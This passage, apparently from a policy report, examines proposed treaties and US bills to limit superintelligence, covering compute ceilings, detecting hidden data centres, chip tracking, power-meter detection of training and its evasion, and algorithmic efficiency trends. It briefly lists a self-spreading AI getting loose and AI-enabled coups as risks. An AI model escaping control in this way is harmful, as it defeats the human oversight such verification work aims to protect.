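The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using today's AI. Member states would move their AI chips into monitored facilities, cap the production of new chips, and restrict exports and cloud access for countries that did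 not join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with three others, all from 2025, that set compute thresholds. These are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, which describes a "pause button" for AI; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre.

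| | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prohibited above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Training licensed or monitored above | none given | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Further training of a finished model prohibited above | none given | 10^23 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Processing speed prohibited above | none given | none given | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |
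| Processing speed licensed or monitored above | none given | 16 H100 chips | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

Scher and colleagues would monitor the activities in the second and last rows, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would require a licence for them. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for changes that make a finished model more capable, however little compute the changes take.

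The strictest ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and the loosest is 10^27, a difference of a factor of 1,000. At roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip, 50,000 H100s would reach the strictest in under six hours and the loosest in about 230 days. The strictest, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, is a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so it would rule out new models trained at close to the scale of today's best. The higher ceilings would allow models well beyond GPT-4, but only with a licence.

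Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 operations a second is equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips, and the limit in *A Narrow Path* to about 10,000. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at 16 H100s, so a university laboratory might have to let inspectors in. Those 16 chips would need about two years at peak speed to reach the draft's training limit. It is hard to say whether anyone could enforce such low limits.

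A training ceiling would limit how capable a single model can become, but it would not stop a company from running millions of copies of a permitted model, which is what someone would need to replace a civil service. A limit on speed could restrict this, provided inspectors counted all the chips under one owner's control together instead of treating each group as a separate system.

### Competition with China and the cost of delay

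The Trump administration opposes mandatory rules of this kind. Executive Order 14409 rejects regulation the administration considers overly burdensome and rules out compulsory licensing before a model's release, though it includes national security measures. In June 2026, Trump also signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

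Trump defended his approach at the United Nations in September. He promised to encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in, compared its importance with that of the Industrial Revolution, and condemned a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China.

Taken literally, Trump's remark about winning implies that superintelligence would bring decisive power and that America should get it first. He may have meant less, since he had just announced that his government would call all AI "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. But other people hold the literal view, and the belief that the winner takes everything supports racing as well as restraint. Supporters of restraint therefore need either a further reason, such as Aguirre's claim that nobody could control superintelligence,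 or a realistic way to stop everyone at once.

Trump's claim of a large lead weakens his case against a pause, since a country that is far ahead could pause and still be ahead. But the lag of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, suggests that the US lead is only about four months, or somewhat more.

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would probably last longer than four months. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President Bush signed the law that created it in November 2002, but Congress assembled it largely from existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit scarce experts and write rules for an unfamiliar technology. A hostile president or Senate could also prolong the pause by failing to appoint or confirm the department's leaders.

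Chinese developers would not necessarily overtake American ones as soon as the American lead ran out. China has far fewer chips for training large models. Its developers also learn from American products and published research, and would have less to learn from if American progress stopped. These are reasons to think *b* would be small during a short pause, but they are weaker for a pause of several years.

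Export controls could keep *b* low without China's agreement. The administration's record on them is mixed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had yet shipped. In November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A government that fears losing the race to China has a strong reason to restrict such sales, whatever it thinks about a pause at home.

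Some people who fear superintelligence doubt that America should pause alone. Casar acknowledged that critics, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also urged an agreement with China on inspections and basic safety standards.

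Other insiders support the ban, including some employees of the companies it would restrain. A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The engineer, speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their support is evidence that some people who know AI well also fear it, but a few endorsements don't show whether most AI researchers would support the bill.

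Casar pointed out that the bill would not pause all AI and said he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. Researchers could still use models below the threshold and those already on the market, which lowers *c*, the ordinary cost of delay. The reduction is smaller if the most valuable discoveries need the more capable models that the pause would prevent.

### The bills after the November elections

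The sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress. By 1 December, Democrats had won at least 259 seats in the next House to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the next Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote.

Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results do not necessarily show support for a ban on superintelligence.

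Neither bill became law before or immediately after the elections. S. 5493 was with the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 with the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, called for a pause, regulation and a ban to top the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

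Trump could also veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all the Democrats supported the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Under the Senate's current rules, they would probably need four Republicans just to end debate.

Narrower measures have better prospects. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Democratic leaders had not settled how Congress would handle AI, and some incoming committee heads were lobbying against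 a special House panel because they wanted to keep the issue for their own committees.

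## Is AI development harder to detect than nuclear weapons work?

A limit on training compute restrains only developers who think someone would notice if they exceeded it. The largest AI data centres are hard to hide, since they use as much electricity as a city and anyone with satellite pictures can watch them grow. A facility with 1,000 chips is harder to detect because its cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's. Critics of precautionary rules doubt that anyone would notice violations, because they believe AI work is much easier to hide than nuclear weapons work. They are wrong about the largest data centres, but closer to right about the smaller facilities. People who make this comparison also tend to overestimate nuclear inspectors, who have missed several secret weapons programmes.

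### What nuclear inspectors look for

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share to around 90% for most weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a different kind of plant separates it from the used fuel. Both routes require rare materials and specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for.

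All but ten states have promised in treaties not to acquire nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains how the IAEA's inspectors check these promises. Each state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, and inspectors visit to verify these accounts. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, though critics think a half or even an eighth of that could be enough. Inspectors return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to discover a loss before anyone could finish a weapon.

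Nuclear inspectors can carefully measure a random sample of containers instead of all of them. Suppose a state takes a little material from 100 of its 1,000 containers. If inspectors measure 22 containers chosen at random, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one that the state has tampered with (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. If the state emptied only two or three containers, the sample would probably miss them, so inspectors also make quick, rough measurements of many more containers.

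Nuclear work also leaves traces that are hard to clean up. Inspectors can test samples from a suspicious site for tiny particles of uranium. At three sites in Iran, they found particles that had come from human activity, and Iran struggled to explain them. Sampling can expose work that has already stopped, but inspectors first have to know where to look.

A nuclear test is much easier to detect. A worldwide network of 300 stations picks up radioactive particles and vibrations in the ground, sea and air, which analysts use to locate explosions. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. However, detecting a test only exposes a weapon that the state has already built.

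### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites. A British minister told Parliament in November 1991 that the agency's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of material (Hansard, 1991). But Iraq had also been building secret nuclear plants. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) reports that these were close to the declared installations. The IAEA later acknowledged that most of the secret activities took place in undeclared buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre.

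David Kay, an inspector who testified to the US Senate in October 1991, estimated that Iraq's nuclear program involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq used an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned soon after the Second World War and that pundits had dismissed as outdated. Britain's Iraq Inquiry cites an assessment that, without the Gulf War, Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993, two years earlier than analysts had thought before the war.

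Before the Gulf War, the press had speculated for years about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme but had no hard information. National governments held the little that was known, according to an IAEA account of the first inspections after the war. Even after inspections began, Iraq denied having a weapons programme until 1995, as the Arms Control Association notes. It released much more information after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country that August, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

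The inspectors missed Iraq's secret sites partly because their agreements with Iraq covered only declared ones. Baker reports that experts think the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find any secret sites. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities while under agreements of this kind. In every case, somebody discovered the programme or the state abandoned it before it produced a bomb. Spies, defectors and war contributed a lot to this result, which is better than the inspectors' own record would suggest.

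Governments responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more of their nuclear activities and gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. Baker found no known case of a state building secret plants for nuclear material while under such a protocol, although few states have tested it. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states with a protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In another 61, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material because it was still checking for undeclared activity.

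### What a data centre reveals

An AI data centre leaves no equivalent of uranium dust, but it uses a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the cooling equipment is so big that large sites are easy to find. The largest known AI data centre by power, in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. The sites Epoch tracks took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1,000 MW, so inspectors would have many chances to photograph them during construction.

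Satellite and aerial images can reveal when a data centre doesn't match its company's claims or permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two examples. In April 2025, the data centre company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new site in the United Arab Emirates were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The same month, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

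In both examples, however, people already knew where to look. Satellites also cannot see the chips inside a building. At Colossus, Epoch used the cooling equipment to estimate a power capacity of roughly 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. Such estimates can distinguish a huge data centre from a small one, but an inspector could not use them to confirm that no chips were missing.

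It is harder still to see what the chips are doing. Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem when a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Experts built a device that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody has a comparable measurement for harmful AI. Inspectors therefore need some access to the machines or their records.

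People who search for data centres therefore combine pictures with building permits, company documents and electricity filings. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that some construction records never become public because state and local laws differ. If researchers can't map every data centre in the United States, where companies boast about them, they would have even more trouble in a secretive country.

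### How small a facility could inspectors find?

In their July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three problems. Inspectors must prevent anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules, keep new chips from going to unmonitored locations, and find existing undeclared chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could solve the first two problems with measures researchers have already proposed. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored facility, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Such factories are too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today. In this respect AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons, since several states have concealed plants for making nuclear material. Koopmanschap and Barten judge only what is technically possible, not whether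 governments would agree to it.

Finding undeclared chips is the problem they think inspectors are most likely to fail at. They compare facilities by the number of H100-equivalents inside:

- **100,000** need around 100 MW. Without deliberate concealment, inspectors can find a facility of this size.
- **10,000** need around 10 MW. They fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but the cooling towers or large chillers give it away. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.
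- **1,000** need around 1 MW. The cooling equipment is of a kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- **100** need around 100 kilowatts and fit in a 12-metre container. From outside, nothing distinguishes them from other commercial equipment.

Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. A facility that draws 10 MW day and night is noticeable, but so are smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. Worldwide, there are an estimated 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors might be able to visit every data centre above 10 MW, but visiting all those above 0.1 MW would take years, and that count excludes other businesses that draw a steady 0.1 MW.

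The evidence for drawing the line at 10,000 H100-equivalents comes largely from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It recognised every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). With so few small facilities, we can't tell whether the program starts to fail at 10 MW or closer to 3 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

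Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. If a program checked pictures of a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in every thousand, inspectors would have about 1,000 false leads to follow up, even if only one facility were hidden. The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about this kind of search. In its report, it describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual and warns that even very large data centres may look too much like other buildings for analysts to find them without prior leads. Better sensors may help. A satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat in enough detail to show temperature differences between buildings, which ordinary pictures do not capture.

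Everything so far assumes the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellite pictures, aerial photographs and electricity records as only partly effective against deliberate concealment of a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective for one with 10,000. They think hiding the larger facility would be difficult, but they can't rule it out. They stress that hardly anyone has studied concealment, so their estimates could be wrong in either direction. A treaty inspector would be looking for states with both a reason to hide their facilities and the money to do it well.

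### What a hidden facility could train

A smaller facility takes longer to train a given model. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand chips would then perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. One thousand chips would take about 290 days.

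The table compares this with the lowest and highest training ceilings in the draft treaties, 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The last column assumes that nobody is hiding the facility.

| Chips | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Could inspectors find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Mostly |
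| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years | Probably not |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years | No |

At a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, a group with only 100 chips is not much of a threat, because its model would be eight years out of date when finished. A group with 1,000 chips is more worrying, because it could exceed the ceiling in under ten months in a building that inspectors would probably overlook. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, even a group with a container of 100 chips could exceed it within a year.

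The strictest treaties are therefore the hardest to verify. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^27 FLOP, a violator would need something like 100,000 chips for most of a year, which would be difficult to keep secret. But that ceiling would also permit much larger training runs than a stricter treaty would.

A violation at the lower ceilings might also matter less, because even 10^25 FLOP is a small training run by 2026 standards. But the resulting model could be more dangerous if developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less compute.

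The table treats each facility separately, but several could train the same model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that better methods of training across many sites could let data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. Inspectors who checked only big facilities would then miss the run.

### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

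For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. As in nuclear accounting, states would declare their chips, inspectors would count them, and cameras would record any removals. The IAEA already uses surveillance and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, according to the US Department of Energy (2021). In one way chips are easier to count than uranium, because each is a separate object, while nuclear material may be a powder or liquid that inspectors must weigh and analyse.

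Future chips might also report their own location. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Since light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. Several servers in different places could narrow down the location. Scher and Thiergart caution that chips would first need much better protection against tampering, or their owners could fake the replies.

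These methods work best for chips that factories have not yet made. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that already exist, Epoch has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Koopmanschap and Barten place 1.12 million in China and attribute 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million untraced.

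They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a million chips could fill 100 facilities of 10,000. Ten thousand chips are only 0.05% of the world's total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.95% of all chips to rule out a secret facility of that size. The limit also assumes that the violator would use untraced chips, but a government could instead take chips from a company known to own them.

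Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The data centres Epoch has located hold only 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a government that could demand records from cloud companies would do much better. But its inspectors would still depend on other governments to do the same.

An incomplete count of existing chips would become more useful over time if inspectors tracked every new chip. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but chips break down and fall behind newer designs, so a hidden stock that the owner could not replace would slowly lose its value. This would help little in the first few years of a treaty, when the hidden chips would be nearly as good as anyone else's.

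### Six layers of checks

Since no method is reliable enough alone, researchers suggest combining several. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of check for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they have done | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
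| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted examine the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips are working, and trusted computers check this against the declared work | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
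| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from spies, computers and communications | Other countries may not trust the findings |

Baker and colleagues consider satellite pictures and public records less robust than the layers, so they treat these as extra help. They think governments could start the last three layers with relatively little preparation. Nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the technology for the other layers, so a violator could probably get around it today.

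Having several layers helps because a violator has to defeat all of them. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a particular violation, together they would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.5^6). A secret facility is harder to detect because inspectors can't attach taps or sensors to chips they haven't found, and security features help only if the hidden chips have them. If only the last three layers work, the chance of detection falls to 88% (1 − 0.5^3). Those three are also unlikely to be independent, because a state can weaken all of them at once by hiring only its most loyal engineers.

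Whistleblowers are more likely when more people know the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone on a project has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person does so is 93% if 27,000 people work on the project, which is Kay's estimate for Iraq's nuclear programme, but only 1% if 100 people do. A hidden facility with 1,000 chips would need far fewer people than a secret enrichment plant, and fewer still if AI did most of the research.

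Iraq is also a reason to be cautious about the 93% figure. Its programme employed many people, yet inspectors had no hard information about it before the war. Most of the staff lived under a dictator who could punish them and their families, and they had no safe way to contact an inspector. Baker and colleagues therefore consider how a treaty could protect whistleblowers from their own governments. A company in a democracy would find it much harder to keep thousands of employees quiet.

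### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The nuclear record suggests that states will tolerate disclosing sensitive sites. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than nuclear inspections, and possibly less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, a tiny fraction of what the AI industry spends on chips.

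Nuclear inspections also started out limited and grew stronger over time. The IAEA's early inspections covered only research reactors, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. Baker recommends that governments build a limited system for AI now, so that they can extend it quickly if they become more worried. But governments gave nuclear inspectors more power only after Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program had nearly succeeded, and they might not get a second chance if a secret AI project succeeded.

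AI facilities would also need frequent inspections. The IAEA bases how often it inspects on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a bomb. By the same reasoning, inspectors would have to visit a facility with 10,000 chips at least every 29 days to stop it from reaching 10^25 FLOP, and one with 100,000 chips every three days. In practice, they would need to monitor such facilities continuously.

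AI development differs most clearly from nuclear weapons work once the work is finished. Inspectors who find a secret enrichment plant can dismantle it and take away the uranium. If they find a secret data centre a day after it has trained a forbidden model, they can take every chip, but somebody may already have copied the weights to another country, and the inspectors would have no reliable way to find out how many copies exist.

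An underground nuclear test can be detected from abroad, but no similar event reveals that an AI model works. States with nuclear weapons often want others to know, because a secret bomb deters nobody and brings no prestige. Companies also like to announce their best models. But someone who wanted AI to help stage a coup would have strong reason to keep it secret, and there might be no outward sign before the coup began.

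A stolen or secretly trained model still needs chips to run. Inspectors could easily miss the few chips that a hacker or a terrorist would use, but replacing a civil service with AI would probably take large data centres, which inspectors have the best chance of finding.

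## How long would limits on computing power keep working?

Limits on compute work only while dangerous AI needs large data centres, which are the ones inspectors are most likely to find. Every year, developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If published estimates are right, a model that would take a small hidden facility a lifetime to train today could be within its reach one to four years from now.

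### Why regulators target chips

A developer needs algorithms, data, researchers and chips. Regulators target chips because they come from a few factories and can be counted as they leave, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy and researchers can emigrate with what they know. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) doubts that anyone will soon make advanced chips without enormous factories, since new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft treaty with the lowest training ceiling, so he is assessing a plan that his own institute favours.

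That plan would cap training runs and gather AI chips in monitored data centres. It would track new chips from the factory so that they went only to those sites. Barnett would also require that each new chip work only if its location has been securely verified, because an owner could otherwise turn the tracking off. People who need only a few chips would mostly rent computing time from a cloud company.

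Inspectors would then have to know what the chips in a declared data centre were doing. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking that the declared work is genuine and checking that nothing was left out. The second check resembles a financial audit. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which by the earlier calculation can do about 10^25 FLOP in a month. If the declared jobs add up to 6 × 10^24, inspectors need an explanation for the other 4 × 10^24. The chips may have been idle, or they may have trained something the operator didn't declare.

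Inspectors could check the declared jobs by repeating a sample of them on separate computers that both sides trust. If states trusted none of these methods, Barnett's last resort would be for them to switch off their chips and let rivals confirm that the machines had no power. A shutdown would be much simpler to verify, but it would also end the AI services that people already use.

### Detecting training from a data centre's power use

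A power meter could help inspectors detect large training runs without requiring them to trust the operator's chips or staff. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results. They repeat this cycle about once a second, and the data centre's power use rises and falls with it. Chips that answer customers' requests usually have no common rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

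*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) describes a program that searches for this rhythm. Real training runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or networks become congested, so the program has to follow a rhythm that drifts. It uses a technique adapted from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves.

Tests of the program used simulated five-minute recordings of a data centre's power use. In each recording, one main job, either a training run or work for customers, accounted for 90% of the peak power, while eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, the program detected at least 96% of the main training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the recordings in which the main job was work for customers. Its metering requirements are modest. The meter must take at least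 two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate would give an honest data centre about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a whole day, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They also simulated operators who knew about the program and tried to evade it. Against the most effective evasion method tested, the combined test caught 44% of training runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the others. In a small experiment, though, this method required 93% more compute to train an equally good model, so a violator would need almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time.

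No one has yet tried the program on a real data centre. The simulated training runs are based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the simulation of customer work themselves and have not compared it with real readings. The figure for the cost of evasion comes from a model with only 30 million weights, far smaller than a frontier model.

The program also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other repetitive work can set it off. If a treaty allowed small training runs, the meter would pick those up too, without showing their size. Total energy use is only a rough guide to size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation. Inspectors could use the meter to decide where to look more closely, but they would need other evidence to prove a violation.

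### What Barnett thinks is reversible

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could stop governments from restraining AI in future, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds ways around the monitoring of known chips | Governments lose track of existing chips | Better algorithms reduce the compute that training needs |
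| AI companies gain political influence | Many more factories make advanced chips | New methods, including longer inference, make models more capable |
| States refuse international inspections | Developers can train dangerous models across small sites | A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Violators face no credible penalty | Restrictions on AI research fail | Somebody releases or steals such a model |
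| | Society comes to depend on AI | An AI that can spread by itself gets loose |
| | Geopolitical changes make agreement harder | |

Most of the reversible developments are political. For example, a state that refuses inspectors this year could admit them next year. Knowledge of a better algorithm can't be undone once it has spread.

Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, to include AI that could cause a catastrophe directly, AI that could greatly speed up the creation of such a system, and anything that people could modify to do either. Someone who thinks that only the first kind needs strict limits would expect several of these dangers to arrive later than he does.

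### How better algorithms shorten a training run

Efficiency gains help hidden facilities most, because inspectors can enforce a lower compute limit only at sites they know about. By the earlier calculation, 100 chips would take about eight years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, an equally capable model will need only a ninth as much after two years, and the same 100 chips could train it in about 11 months.

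In the highest published estimate Barnett cites, compute needs fall sixtyfold a year. At that rate, they would fall by a factor of 60 × 60 = 3,600 in two years, and the same 100 chips would finish in about 19 hours.

| Annual efficiency gain | Time today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 years | 2.7 years | 11 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
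| 60-fold | 8 years | 7 weeks | 19 hours | 19 minutes |

A model that now takes a container of chips eight years to train would take under a year after three years of progress at even the lowest rate, and inspectors could not recognise the facility from outside. A sixtyfold gain each year would cut the run to 19 minutes, but that is hard to believe, because the rate was measured over a short period and may not continue for three years.

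A higher ceiling would last longer. A facility with 1,000 chips, which inspectors would probably overlook, would need 79 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest ceiling in the draft treaties. Training efficiency would have to improve 79-fold before the facility could match, in a year, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP at today's efficiency. That would take about four years at threefold annual gains (3^4 = 81), just under two at tenfold and slightly more than one at sixtyfold. This assumes the owner learns of each improvement immediately and never gets more chips.

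These figures describe how long a ceiling would hold if research continued as before. Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. They could interview researchers regularly. A state might also struggle to recruit researchers secretly, because relatively few people can now advance the frontier. If AI took over the research, however, interviews with people would reveal much less.

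### Why estimates range from 3 to 60

The low and high estimates cover different years and different kinds of training. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the usual figure of about threefold comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. MIRI's analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages, such as training a model to reason before it answers.

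MIRI estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given test score had fallen. For each score, the analyst fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 each year. A weighted average, for which the analyst chose how much each line should count, implied a factor of 60. Much of the difference therefore comes from how the analyst combined the same data. The analyst's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

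Other estimates are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, citing research from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one measure of capability, estimates sixfold, but its results range from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on the method. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho raises his best guess to tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

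All these researchers lack good data. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, so researchers may have to estimate a trend from a handful of models. Developers also train their models to do well on popular tests, which can make progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

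He suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data. One way to get such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with only 3% of the compute. Distillation could help a secret project copy a frontier model's abilities, but it would help much less in surpassing every existing model. A treaty that stopped frontier progress would also leave secret projects without better models to distill.

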